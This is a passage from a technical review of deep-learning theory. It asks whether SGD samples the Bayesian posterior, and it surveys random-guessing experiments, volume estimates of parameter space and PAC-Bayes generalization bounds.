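| SGD, average of 50 networks | 88.49% | 76.99% | 91.52% |
| SGLD, average of many samples | 89.32% | 78.80% | 91.54% |

HMC's 6-point lead over one SGD network is weak evidence against the sampler claim, because averaging 50 SGD networks removes about 5 points of it. A fairer test compares the two averages. If SGD drew from the posterior, the average of many SGD networks should predict much as the average of many posterior samples does. On normal images the two averages gave nearly the same predictions, though the SGD average agreed with HMC less often than the HMC chains agreed with one another. Some of that difference could come from averaging only 50 networks.

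On corrupted images, the SGD average was 6 points more accurate than HMC, and the two gave the same label only 79.29% of the time, while HMC chains agreed with each other 86.00% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with SGD and HMC sampling the same functions. Agreement on normal images can hide differences in how the functions behave elsewhere, as a small test set can in the experiments on P_SGD(f|S). However, SGD and HMC also used different priors, since the penalty on large weights in the SGD runs corresponded to a prior with half the variance of HMC's. Izmailov and colleagues found that the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy on normal images, but that does not show whether it matters on corrupted ones.

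Although SGLD has the strongest theoretical justification for sampling from the posterior, it agreed with HMC no more often than the 50 SGD networks did, even after 10,000 epochs. HMC is not guaranteed to sample perfectly either. Its three chains made similar predictions, but some individual weights had clearly not converged to a common distribution.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared individual solutions instead of averages. They trained many copies of a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior nearby. When they sorted the solutions into clusters, SGD favoured one cluster in a way the posterior did not. The two distributions agreed almost entirely only after the researchers tempered SGD's, which changes how sharply probability concentrates on the favoured solutions. The experiment therefore supports a systematic relation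 between SGD and the posterior, but not equality. It also relies on SGLD for the posterior, an approximation that guess and check avoids.

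## Training by random guessing, and the dispute over its results

Guess and check draws parameters at random until they fit the training data. This samples the Bayesian posterior without assuming infinitely wide networks or waiting for a noisy process to settle. Each draw is independent of the previous ones, and a network with one error is rejected just as a network with ten is. Madhow and Wang call a random choice among fitting parameters the "dumbest possible" learning rule, because it does not take simplicity into account.

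### What guessing costs

Finding one network that fits the training set takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the prior probability that a random network labels the whole set correctly. If random networks did no better than chance, n images from two classes would take 2^n draws on average, which is 65,536 for 16 images and about 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, 16 images would take 10^16.

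Real networks do not behave like coin flips. Peleg and Hein note that random networks may favour giving every image the same label, which can make them worse than coin flips at fitting a very small training set. But the architecture's bias can also make guessing much cheaper. Suppose that 100 out of a million draws fit 16 images, and that these 100 networks label a new image correctly 83% of the time. About 83 of the million draws then fit all 17 images, so the extra image raises the cost by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2. In general,

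P(S and a new example) = P(S) × (share of fitting networks that get the new example right)

The number of guesses needed therefore grows more slowly with the size of the training set when guessed networks generalize well. Peleg and Hein guessed networks that fit 128 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. If each image had an independent 50% chance of being labelled correctly, this would have taken about 3 × 10^38 guesses per network, so the architecture must strongly favour labellings like the true one. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to classify, their largest training set had 24 images.

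Guessing is impractical on ordinary training sets, even if the guessed networks generalize well. If they labelled each new image correctly 99% of the time, adding 10,000 images to the training set would multiply the expected number of guesses by about 4 × 10^43. This is why all the guessing experiments in this dispute are small, whichever side ran them.

### The experiments that began the dispute

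In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that guess and check reaches test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there are few training examples. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 parameters. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and trained on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

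Chiang described the work in a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. The network is large enough, relative to these training sets, to label every training image correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test examples, but random guessing seldom produces fits that generalize so badly. The guessed networks also did much better than linear models on MNIST, so the task was not easy enough for every fit to generalize well.

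To explain the result, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis. They wrote that networks' implicit bias "may arise from the volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape" (quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*), where a basin is a region of parameters with low loss. On this view, SGD's own bias has only a secondary effect.

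They also tried two gradient-free methods that are more efficient than guessing. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, while Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best solution so far. These methods could handle more training images and more classes, and their test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. But Chiang acknowledged that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods work by local improvement, so where they end depends on the starting point and the slopes around it, as with SGD. The experiments show that a network can generalize without gradients, but local search could add its own bias.

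### Comparing networks at equal loss

The claim that guessing matches SGD depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared them. With two classes, the network has one output for each class and chooses the larger. Let m be the output for the right class minus the output for the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Any positive m gives the right label, but a larger m gives a lower loss. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies m by ten (if there is no bias term), which lowers the loss without changing any labels. To remove this effect, Chiang and colleagues divided each layer's weights by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, before calculating the loss. They then sorted the networks that fit the training data into bins by this normalized loss and compared guessing with SGD within each bin.

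Within a bin, the two methods had similar test accuracy. Networks in lower-loss bins had higher test accuracy, even though every network compared fit the training data. Chiang said in the talk that without the bins SGD would perform "much much better", because most guessed networks have relatively high losses.

Comparing SGD and guessing only within loss bins can hide a large difference in their average accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that networks with low normalized loss average 96% test accuracy and those with high loss average 82%, whichever method finds them. If 90% of SGD's networks have low loss but only 1% of guessed ones do, SGD averages 94.6% and guessing 82.1%, even though the two methods do equally well within each bin.

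The binned comparison therefore tests whether SGD has any useful preference beyond its preference for low-loss networks. That preference is itself an optimizer bias, because the Bayesian posterior includes every network that fits, whatever its loss. One could defend the comparison by saying that SGD is designed to minimize loss, so no hidden bias is needed to explain the preference. But SGD minimizes the ordinary loss, which it could lower just by enlarging the weights. If it also lowers the normalized loss, that is a further tendency of the training procedure.

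### Uniform sampling or the loss landscape?

Teney and colleagues accept that guessed networks generalize but consider the phrase "loss landscapes" slightly misleading. The experiment still worked when they used squared error instead of cross-entropy, but not when they used their unbiased learner. They therefore credit the result to uniform sampling of the weights, which is unlikely to find the low-loss solutions that generalize poorly. They suggest "Uniformly Sampling the Weight Space Is All You Need" as a better title.

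Neither of their two tests measures what SGD adds, but changing the architecture is more informative than changing the loss. If a guessed network passes or fails based only on the labels it predicts, changing the loss cannot affect which networks pass, only which bins they fall into. Changing the architecture does affect which networks pass, and the failure of the unbiased learner shows that guessing works only with a suitable parameter-function map.

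### The objection about starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and concluded that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from weights between −1 and 1. The standard method for ReLU networks, Kaiming initialization, usually draws the weights of a unit with k inputs from between −√(6/k) and √(6/k), so units with more inputs get smaller weights. For MNIST digits, each unit in LeNet's first fully connected layer has 256 inputs, so its weights lie within about 0.15 of zero. The range from −1 to 1 is more than six times as wide. These ratios multiply across the five layers, making the network's outputs about 1,100 times as large.

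Such large outputs nearly stop SGD as soon as the network fits. The push that an example gives to the parameters is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

For a correctly classified image with m = 0.1, this factor is 0.48. If m is 1,100 times larger, at 110, the factor is about 10^(−48). A misclassified image has a negative m and still produces a large gradient, so SGD keeps changing the weights until the last training error disappears, then barely changes them. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradients during training. In their view, Chiang and colleagues had compared guessing with SGD that had stopped too early.

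To measure the effect, they used each method with each choice of starting weights to generate 2,000 LeNet networks that fit the training set. The training set had eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, and the test set had 2,008 images. SGD ran for 60 epochs with a batch size of 2 and a fixed learning rate, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

| Method | Random weights | Mean test accuracy |
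|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard initialization | 96.3% |

Guessing gave about the same accuracy with the standard weights, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change the chosen label. A ReLU unit turns a sum z into max(0, z), and for any positive number γ,

max(0, γz) = γ × max(0, z)

Multiplying all the weights of one layer by γ therefore multiplies everything after it by γ, including both final outputs. If the outputs for the two classes were 2 and 1, multiplying a layer by 5 makes them 10 and 5. The network still predicts the first class, but the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.007 if that class is correct. Uniform weights between −1 and 1 and uniform Kaiming weights differ only by such a factor in each layer, so guess and check finds the same classifiers with the same probabilities using either.

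(The identity is exact only when later layers have no bias terms, because rescaling one layer's weights does not rescale the biases after it. Peleg and Hein's parameter counts include bias terms, which their formula omits. In practice, the scale of the weights made little difference to their guessed networks.)

The same pattern appeared with training sets of 4 and 32 images, with the digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Each of these comparisons used a single subset of training images, so exact figures such as 96.3% depend partly on which 16 digits the researchers chose. That choice is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 13 points that recurs in other tasks.

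However, early stopping does not explain everything that Chiang reported. In Peleg and Hein's version with weights between −1 and 1, SGD and guessing had similar accuracy even without sorting by loss, whereas Chiang said that SGD was much better without sorting because it found lower losses. The original SGD runs may have used different training settings and not stopped as early. If so, the main problem was sorting by loss, more than the starting weights, because sorting hid an advantage that SGD already had.

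### Does SGD do more than find low loss?

Chiang and colleagues' argument could still hold despite this objection if low normalized loss explained all of SGD's advantage. Peleg and Hein tested this on networks with standard starting weights, early in training. After one epoch, which is eight steps with 16 images and a batch size of 2, these networks had about the same range of normalized losses as the guessed networks but were more accurate, both on average and within each loss bin. So on this task SGD seems to be biased toward functions that generalize well, even among networks with the same normalized loss. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that SGD and guessing are equivalent at equal loss, though it comes from one pair of digits and one training set.

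They also ran SGD starting from 500 networks that guess and check had already found, all of which fit all 16 images. SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%, and almost all of them improved. Their final accuracies and normalized losses were much like those of networks trained from ordinary random weights, so starting from a perfect fit gave no advantage.

SGD can improve a network that already fits the training images because cross-entropy is never exactly zero. It keeps increasing m on those images, and in these experiments this also increased their distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one label to the other. All of the gain came after the training error reached zero, which is about when Mingard and colleagues stopped most of the runs they compared with the posterior.

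Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy a small share of the volume of networks that fit the training data. The volume hypothesis still holds if 80% accuracy counts as generalizing well, but it fails if the standard is 95%. The claim that SGD samples the posterior doesn't depend on such a threshold, and it clearly fails here because SGD moves networks found by guessing to functions that guessing rarely finds.

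### Width, and a reversal caused by normalization

Making a network wider usually helps when SGD trains it, even if the narrower network could already fit the data. Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by random guessing also improve with width. This would strongly support the volume hypothesis, because it would mean that good solutions take up a larger share of the volume in wider networks. But they compared networks of different widths at the same normalized loss, and Peleg and Hein found that the result depends on how one normalizes.

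Chiang and colleagues in effect divided the network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms. This works for networks of the same shape but treats wide networks differently from narrow ones. A layer that passes on k signals unchanged has k weights equal to one and the rest equal to zero, so its norm is √k. With 4 signals the norm is 2, and with 100 it is 10. Neither layer changes its signals, but normalization shrinks the wide network's output five times as much, which makes its loss look higher when its predicted labels are correct.

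Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by how steeply it changes as the image changes. If m is 3 and changes by at most 1.5 per unit of distance between images, the nearest image with a different label is at least 2 units away. This lower bound does not depend on how many weights the network uses to compute the function. The maximum steepness is hard to find, so they used the steepest value among the training and test images. That value can be too low, in which case the calculated distance is not a guaranteed lower bound.

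Guessed networks in a fixed loss bin become more accurate as width increases under the weight-based measure, but less accurate under the steepness-based measure. The reversal makes sense if changing the width shifts the losses of all the networks. Among networks of the same width, those with lower loss tend to be more accurate. If a measure assigns higher losses to wide networks overall, only those that are unusually good for their width land in a given bin. If it assigns them lower losses, mediocre ones land there instead. Accuracy within the bin can therefore change with width even if the networks' overall accuracy does not.

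Average test accuracy avoids the problem because it needs no normalization. Peleg and Hein measured it for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. They used 100 networks that fit the training data for each setting and repeated the experiment on four training subsets. For MNIST, the LeNet versions had 269 to 43,746 parameters, and even the smallest could fit any labelling of the 32 training images.

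SGD improved with width on all the tasks. Guessing stayed about the same, apart from slight gains among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a guessed network fit the training data also stayed nearly constant. These two results for guessing are closely linked, since the probability of fitting each additional image depends on how well the networks that fit the earlier ones generalize. They also agree with Teney and colleagues' finding that width does not change the complexity of random networks. Alexander and colleagues later proved that, for a simplified class of networks, guessing gets worse with width.

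The benefit of width in these experiments therefore comes from SGD. Extra width neither helped networks found by guessing nor made them overfit, and the lack of overfitting is hard to explain by counting parameters. As width increased, SGD also found networks with decision boundaries further from the training images, while this distance increased only slightly with guessing.

Peleg and Hein then trained the narrowest network on 400 images. It still fit them perfectly, and it generalized well. So even the narrowest network has parameter settings that generalize well, but SGD does not find them when it has only a few images to learn from. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimizer could find these settings, and whether the trend towards larger networks is partly due to how SGD works.

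### Depth

Depth had a different effect. Peleg and Hein started with a narrow five-layer LeNet and repeatedly removed its largest layer until the network had one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. For MNIST, this reduced the parameter count from 4,753 to 198.

Networks found by guessing always did worse as depth increased. Networks trained with SGD also did worse with depth on harder tasks, such as telling 3s from 5s or birds from ships, but did about the same when telling 0s from 7s. Deeper networks were less likely to fit the training data by chance, and both methods found solutions closer to the decision boundary in deeper networks. Because guessing and SGD followed similar trends, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from added depth to the architecture. They suggest that SGD's bias toward simpler solutions compensates for this harm on easy tasks.

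This attribution is less secure than the one for width. As width increased, SGD improved while guessing did not, so something about SGD must have made the difference. As depth increased, both methods got worse, but they may have done so for partly different reasons, since a deeper network may be harder to optimize as well as more prone to complex functions. Each added layer also added parameters. The width experiments suggest that the number of parameters is not what hurts guessing, but they varied that number by widening layers rather than adding them.

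Deep networks generalize very well when there is enough training data, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that networks found by guessing would also generalize well with enough data, but guessing takes too much computation to check this. Width and depth had the same effects with 128 images of 0s and 7s, the easiest pair, as with 32. Pakman and colleagues found the shrinking advantage of gradient training using training sets of up to 600 images, which they could study because they estimated volumes instead of guessing.

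## Measuring volumes when guessing is too slow

Guessing becomes impractical with ten classes or a few hundred images. The researchers in this section instead estimated how much of the parameter space contains networks that fit the training data and have a given test accuracy. They borrowed their methods from physicists, who have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of atoms that have a given energy.

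*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a single unit that has 100 inputs and weights of either −1 or 1. The weights have 2^100 possible settings, about 1.3 × 10^30. Trying them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

### A random walk that avoids familiar states

Twenty on-off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. If a setting's score is the number of switches that are on, 184,756 settings have a score of 10 and only one has a score of 20, so random draws find that one about once in a million tries. A walk that flips one random switch at a time also spends nearly all its time near 10. But if the walk visited each setting in inverse proportion to the number of settings with the same score, each of the 21 scores, including 20, would get an equal share of the visits.

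To walk this way, one needs to know g, the number of settings with each score, which is the very thing one wants to find. In 2001, Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, showed how to start from a wrong guess and correct it along the way:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every score, and set a visit counter for every score to 0.
2. Propose a small random change, such as flipping one switch.
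3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old score) / g(new score)). Moves to a score with a lower estimate always go ahead, and moves to a score with a much higher estimate seldom do.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current score by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to its counter. Do this even if the walk stayed where it was.
5. Once every score has at least 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counters, replace f with its square root and carry on. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

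If the estimate for a score is too low, the walk goes there too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The visits even out only when the estimates are roughly in the right proportions. A large f at the start moves the walk quickly through all the scores but leaves the estimates crude, and smaller values of f then refine them. The result gives only the ratios between values of g, which is enough to compare volumes. On a 32 × 32 grid of simple magnets, a problem with a known exact answer, the average error in the logarithm of g was 0.035%.

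For a neural network, the settings are the parameters, and the score can be the network's performance on the training set paired with its performance on the test set. Mele and colleagues recorded only the training error, so they did not measure generalization. Adding the test set makes the walk depend on the test labels. The walk can still measure volumes, but it is not a way to train a network.

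### Typical networks at the same training loss

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to small ReLU networks that had to separate two interleaved spirals of points, with 40 points in the training set. Weights can ordinarily take any value, which makes the total volume infinite, so Zhang restricted every parameter to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer, and treated all values in that range as equally likely. The "entropy" in the title is the physicists' term for the logarithm of a volume.

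For each level of training loss L, Zhang averaged the test accuracy a over all the parameter settings with that loss:

average accuracy at L = Σ a × V(L, a) / Σ V(L, a)

Here V(L, a) is the volume of the settings with training loss L and test accuracy a. Across eight combinations of network size and training time, this average was between 83% and 87%. Networks that Adam had trained to the same loss scored between 71% and 78%.

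Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to larger networks and real data in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, which later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. Changing one parameter at a time is slow because every change means running the whole network again. For the larger networks, they simulated the parameters as the coordinates of moving atoms, with the training loss as their potential energy, so that each step moves all the parameters at once. The correction for familiar states works as before. This version needs smooth quantities because it uses slopes, so for digits they replaced test accuracy with a smoothed approximation.

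The table compares networks from the largest volume at a given low training loss with networks that SGD had trained to the same loss.

| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Largest-volume networks against SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much more accurate |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST, ten digits | 250 | 362 | 76% against 68% at a loss of 0.04 |
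| Electronic property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |
| CIFAR-10, deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | More accurate |

For the polymers, they trained only the last part of a language model that reads chemical formulas. As a check, they ran an ordinary simulation of the MNIST network at low temperature, which should drift towards the largest volumes if it runs long enough. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%. It also rose across the moments when the training loss was between 0.040 and 0.041, so the falling loss does not explain all the improvement.

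Yang and colleagues call this a high-entropy advantage. It supports the volume hypothesis, but it is as much a problem for the sampler claim as Peleg and Hein's results, which depart from the claim's prediction in the opposite direction. If SGD sampled networks in proportion to volume, it would perform as well as the typical network at each loss, but here it did worse.

The advantage shrank as the networks got wider. Yang and colleagues varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units on a version of the spiral task in which the network predicts a number at each point. The advantage was gone at 1,000 units, or about a million parameters. (They used Adam for the comparison on this task because SGD did much worse.) On house prices it had almost disappeared at 100 units, and on polymers it was gone at 50. They had expected a change like this because very wide networks behave like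 Gaussian processes. Another plausible reason is that SGD performs poorly on narrow networks, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and closes the gap as the width grows. People usually use wide networks in practice.

The comparison is also made at equal loss, as was the one by Chiang and colleagues that began the dispute over guessing. Most guessed networks have relatively high losses. On MNIST, the accuracy of the largest-volume networks began to rise when the loss fell to about 0.37 and levelled off at about 0.02. A typical network with very low loss can therefore be more accurate than one trained with SGD, even if a typical network that fits the training data is not.

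### Random fitting with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues counted training errors instead of using the loss, as in guess and check. They used networks in which every weight is −1 or 1, so the number of settings is finite and all of them can be equally likely. The base model has one convolutional layer, 64 hidden units and 75,958 weights. The deeper model has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images, drawn evenly from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

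To save time, they confined the walk to networks with at most five training errors and to a 10-point window of test accuracies around the accuracy with the largest volume. They divided this window into overlapping ranges, ran a separate walker for each range on its own processor, and occasionally swapped networks between neighbouring walkers. The longest run still took 645 hours.

Among the networks with no training errors, the volume fell so steeply on both sides of its peak that guess and check would almost always land close to it. The accuracy at the peak is therefore a good estimate of what random fitting would achieve. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method that applies Adam's updates to ordinary weights and rounds them to −1 or 1 whenever the network computes an output. These are the results for the base model on MNIST:

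| Training images | Random fitting | Full-batch gradient descent | Gap | Mini-batch SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The accuracy gap between gradient training and random fitting, in percentage points, generally shrinks with more data, although the ratio of random fitting's errors to full-batch gradient descent's grows. From 30 to 300 images, the gap narrowed for every model on both datasets. From 300 to 600 images with full-batch training, it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST and narrowed in the other five cases. With mini-batches, it widened in three of the six cases, by at most 1.1 points. Some of this variation may be noise, since the deeper model's accuracy under full-batch training had a reported spread of 5.8 points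 at 300 images and 4.3 at 600. Gradient training was more accurate in every comparison, by at least 5.4 points.

The effects of width and depth differ between studies. With random fitting, the wider model was slightly more accurate in five of six comparisons, and depth had mixed effects. Neither result matches what Peleg and Hein found for guessing. On the spirals, Zhang found that among networks with no training errors, deeper ones did better and wider ones did worse, and called the width result counter-intuitive.

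Pakman and colleagues propose that the amount of data explains why earlier results disagree. SGD beat guessing in tests with few images, but the largest-volume networks beat SGD in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which Pakman and colleagues place in a high-data regime. The training set sizes don't fit this explanation well. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues' largest-volume networks led SGD by 8 points, whereas with 300 MNIST images random fitting trailed full-batch gradient descent by 8 to 17 points. Something else must account for most of that difference. The experiments also differed in network size (362 parameters in one network and at least 75,958 in the others), in whether the loss was held fixed, and in whether the weights were binary.

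Some of the gap in the table may be peculiar to binary weights, and ordinary networks could have a smaller one. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, studied a single unit with binary weights that learns from labels produced by another such unit. Nearly all of its solutions are isolated, meaning that you have to flip a sizeable share of the weights to reach another solution. Simple learning algorithms nevertheless find solutions in rare, dense clusters, and these solutions generalize better than typical ones. A multilayer binary network trained on MNIST behaved similarly. When the researchers moved it at random among solutions, it generalized less well than it had at the start. Pakman and colleagues present their networks as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

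### The volume around one trained network

The Wang–Landau walk surveys the whole parameter space, which is infeasible for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose developed a method that takes less computation. It starts from one trained network and measures how far the parameters can move before the network's behaviour changes.

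They pick a random direction in parameter space and search for the distance r at which the network's outputs have changed too much. Their measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as the probabilities move apart. The usual limit was 0.01. For a network with n parameters,

volume = volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions × average of r^n

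The exponent makes this average hard to estimate. With a million parameters, a direction that is only 0.1% longer than another contributes about 10^434 times as much. Nearly all of the volume may lie along a few long directions that random sampling misses, so the estimate is almost always far too small. To reduce the problem, the method samples more heavily from directions in which the network is likely to be insensitive, using statistics that Adam already collects during training, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so when two versions of the estimator disagree by a wide margin, the larger answer is the better one.

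The formula above measures ordinary geometric volume, which can be infinite. In one of Scherlis and Belrose's digit datasets, some pixels are blank in every image used for the measurement, so the weights for those pixels can take any value without changing any output. They therefore weight each region by the distribution of the network's starting parameters, usually a bell curve. The volume then becomes the probability that a random draw from this distribution lands near the trained network and behaves like it.

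The choice of distribution can change which of two regions is larger. If a single parameter is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the interval from 3 to 4 has a volume of 10% and the interval from 0 to 0.5 has 5%. Under a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the first has about 0.13% and the second about 19%. With millions of parameters, such differences multiply. The box that Yang and colleagues used also affects the volumes, because it limits how far a network can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights. They report that changing the box's size within reason did not change their results qualitatively.

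For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000, roughly the chance of picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The volume fell during training, quickly at first and then smoothly. If volume measures simplicity, the network became more complex as it learned.

The test most relevant to generalization used an image network with 3.4 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose trained one copy normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy fitted the training data but generalized worse, and its final volume was smaller. Its volume was larger than the normal copy's for much of training, but fell below it at about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned copy's errors on the two kinds of unseen images began to diverge sharply. The poisoned copy's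 final volume was smaller even when they measured volume only on clean training images, on which both copies performed well.

The volume hypothesis predicts this result, but the test is weak. Poisoning is meant to steer training away from its usual solutions, so the comparison cannot show what determines which solution SGD reaches without it. The method also measures only the region that straight lines from one network can reach, while many separate regions of parameter space may produce the same function. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

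### What more data does to the volumes

A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, and it generalizes far better than a network trained on those 60 alone. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) suggest that training on the 60 never finds this network because the low-loss region around it has too little volume. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume of the region around each one where the loss on a small training set stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. Their method also uses random directions, 500 for each network, but scales them by the size of the weights instead of using a bell curve.

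Networks trained on few examples had much larger volumes than networks trained on more data. One fully connected network reached 67.5% accuracy after training on 0.1% of MNIST and 97.7% after training on all of it, so in this setting the worse solution had the larger volume. Wrong labels shrink volumes even faster than extra correct ones. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set noticeably reduced the volume. Most small regions therefore probably contain networks that generalize badly, and only a few contain excellent ones.

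Adding data removes the large, mediocre regions. A network trained on 60 digits soon exceeds the loss threshold when new digits are added, and its volume drops to zero. The remaining regions are smaller than the ones removed, but they are now the largest. On image tasks the shrinkage followed a power law over three orders of magnitude. If D is the number of training examples, the largest distance found in any direction was proportional to D^α, with α about −0.18 for the fully connected MNIST network. Ten times as much data shortens that distance by about a third. For a convolutional network α was about −0.09, and in general the distance shrank less for networks that did better with little data.

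The pattern did not hold everywhere. On a spiral classification task and on arithmetic with remainders, training on larger datasets sometimes found a solution with a smaller volume than solutions found with still more data. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can add up to a large total, so training may still be likely to end in one of them. That is true, but a method that measures one region at a time cannot check this explanation, and if we accept it, almost no result of the method could refute the hypothesis.

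The arithmetic task also shows grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Fan and colleagues found that the volume around the network fell steadily during this period, while test accuracy eventually jumped. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, which uses the atom simulation, reports instead that the high-entropy advantage is especially strong in grokking. Both findings can be right because the first concerns the region around a single network and the second concerns the total volume at a given loss. Generalizing solutions could each occupy a small volume and still be the most common kind.

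### Different claims under one name

These studies all refer to a volume hypothesis but define it differently. Pakman and colleagues use the term for a claim about which parameters, among those that fit the training data, take up most of the volume, and they use gradient descent only for comparison. Fan and colleagues use it for the claim that gradient descent tends to find solutions with large volumes. They treat the idea that those solutions generalize as a separate assumption, the flat minima hypothesis. Their result on small training sets supports their volume hypothesis but contradicts the flat minima hypothesis.

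Scherlis and Belrose also give several versions of a claim about training. The strongest is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior over parameters, which they think is probably false. A weaker version is that training favours whole regions in proportion to their volume, though it does not necessarily spread evenly within each one. We should not expect an even spread within a region, because gradient descent approaches the bottom of a valley much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones.

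They express the mildest version with an identity. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data,

log [P_OPT(A) / P_OPT(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

The density is the probability that training ends in a region, divided by the region's volume. If training sampled from the posterior and the two regions had the same loss, their densities would be equal and the last term would be zero. The mildest version of the claim requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term. Suppose A has a million times the volume of B, but the density in B is 1,000 times the density in A. Training then ends in A 1,000 times as often as in B. The larger region is still the more likely one, but the posterior odds for it are 1,000 times too high.

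None of the volume estimates measures the density term, because measuring it requires knowing how often training ends in each region. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting points from which training reaches a given behaviour. These starting points form the behaviour's basin of attraction, which Mingard and colleagues reasoned about but did not measure.

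## Proofs that typical fitting networks generalize

Researchers can estimate volumes only for small networks or for the region around a single trained network. A proof can cover networks of any size, and several papers prove versions of the volume hypothesis. They all use the same argument about guess and check.

### Why guessing seldom overfits

Let p be the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the target function, the rule that produced the labels. The target fits every training set, so guess and check stops when it reaches the target, if not earlier. It therefore takes at most 1/p draws on average.

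Now consider a function with an error rate above ε on new inputs. It fits n independently drawn examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Guess and check can return such a function only if one of the roughly 1/p functions it tries fits by luck, and the probability of that is at most about (1/p) × e^(−εn). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

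ε = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / n

The formula also follows from comparing volumes. Averaged over training sets, the inaccurate functions that fit have a combined prior probability of at most e^(−εn), while all the fitting functions together have at least p. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the same bound without approximation.

Suppose p = 2^(−100) and n = 1,000. Then ln(1/p) is 69.3, and with δ = 5% the error is at most 7.2%. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved a version with slightly larger constants, which gives 8.0%. Guessing could take about 10^30 draws, but the bound depends on that number only through its logarithm. Halving p doubles the expected number of draws and raises the bound by 0.07 percentage points.

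Classical theory gives almost the same formula for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of functions, with the length of the list in place of 1/p. Pakman and colleagues point out this parallel, in which the probability of the target replaces the number of parameters or functions.

The bound's usefulness depends on the prior. The seven-input network from the earlier experiments can compute about 2^128 functions. If all were equally likely, the bound for 64 random examples would be 143%, which guarantees nothing. But the most common function actually has a probability of about 1.1%, which gives a bound of 12%.

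Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the volume of inaccurate networks for a single training set. Except with probability δ over the choice of training set, the share of fitting networks with an error of ε or more is below

δ = 2 × exp(−[εn − ln(1/p)] / 6)

With the same p and n, fewer than one fitting network in a billion has an error of 20% or more. This is the volume hypothesis as a theorem, provided p is not too small for the amount of data.

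### Bounds for image networks

On a real task, nobody knows the target function, so nobody can calculate p. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set, which they could estimate from the training set alone. Their bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average error of functions drawn from a distribution that may depend on the data. For the Bayesian posterior, it becomes

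−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

Here ε is the average error. P(S) is at least p because it includes the target's own probability, so this bound can be much tighter than one based on p.

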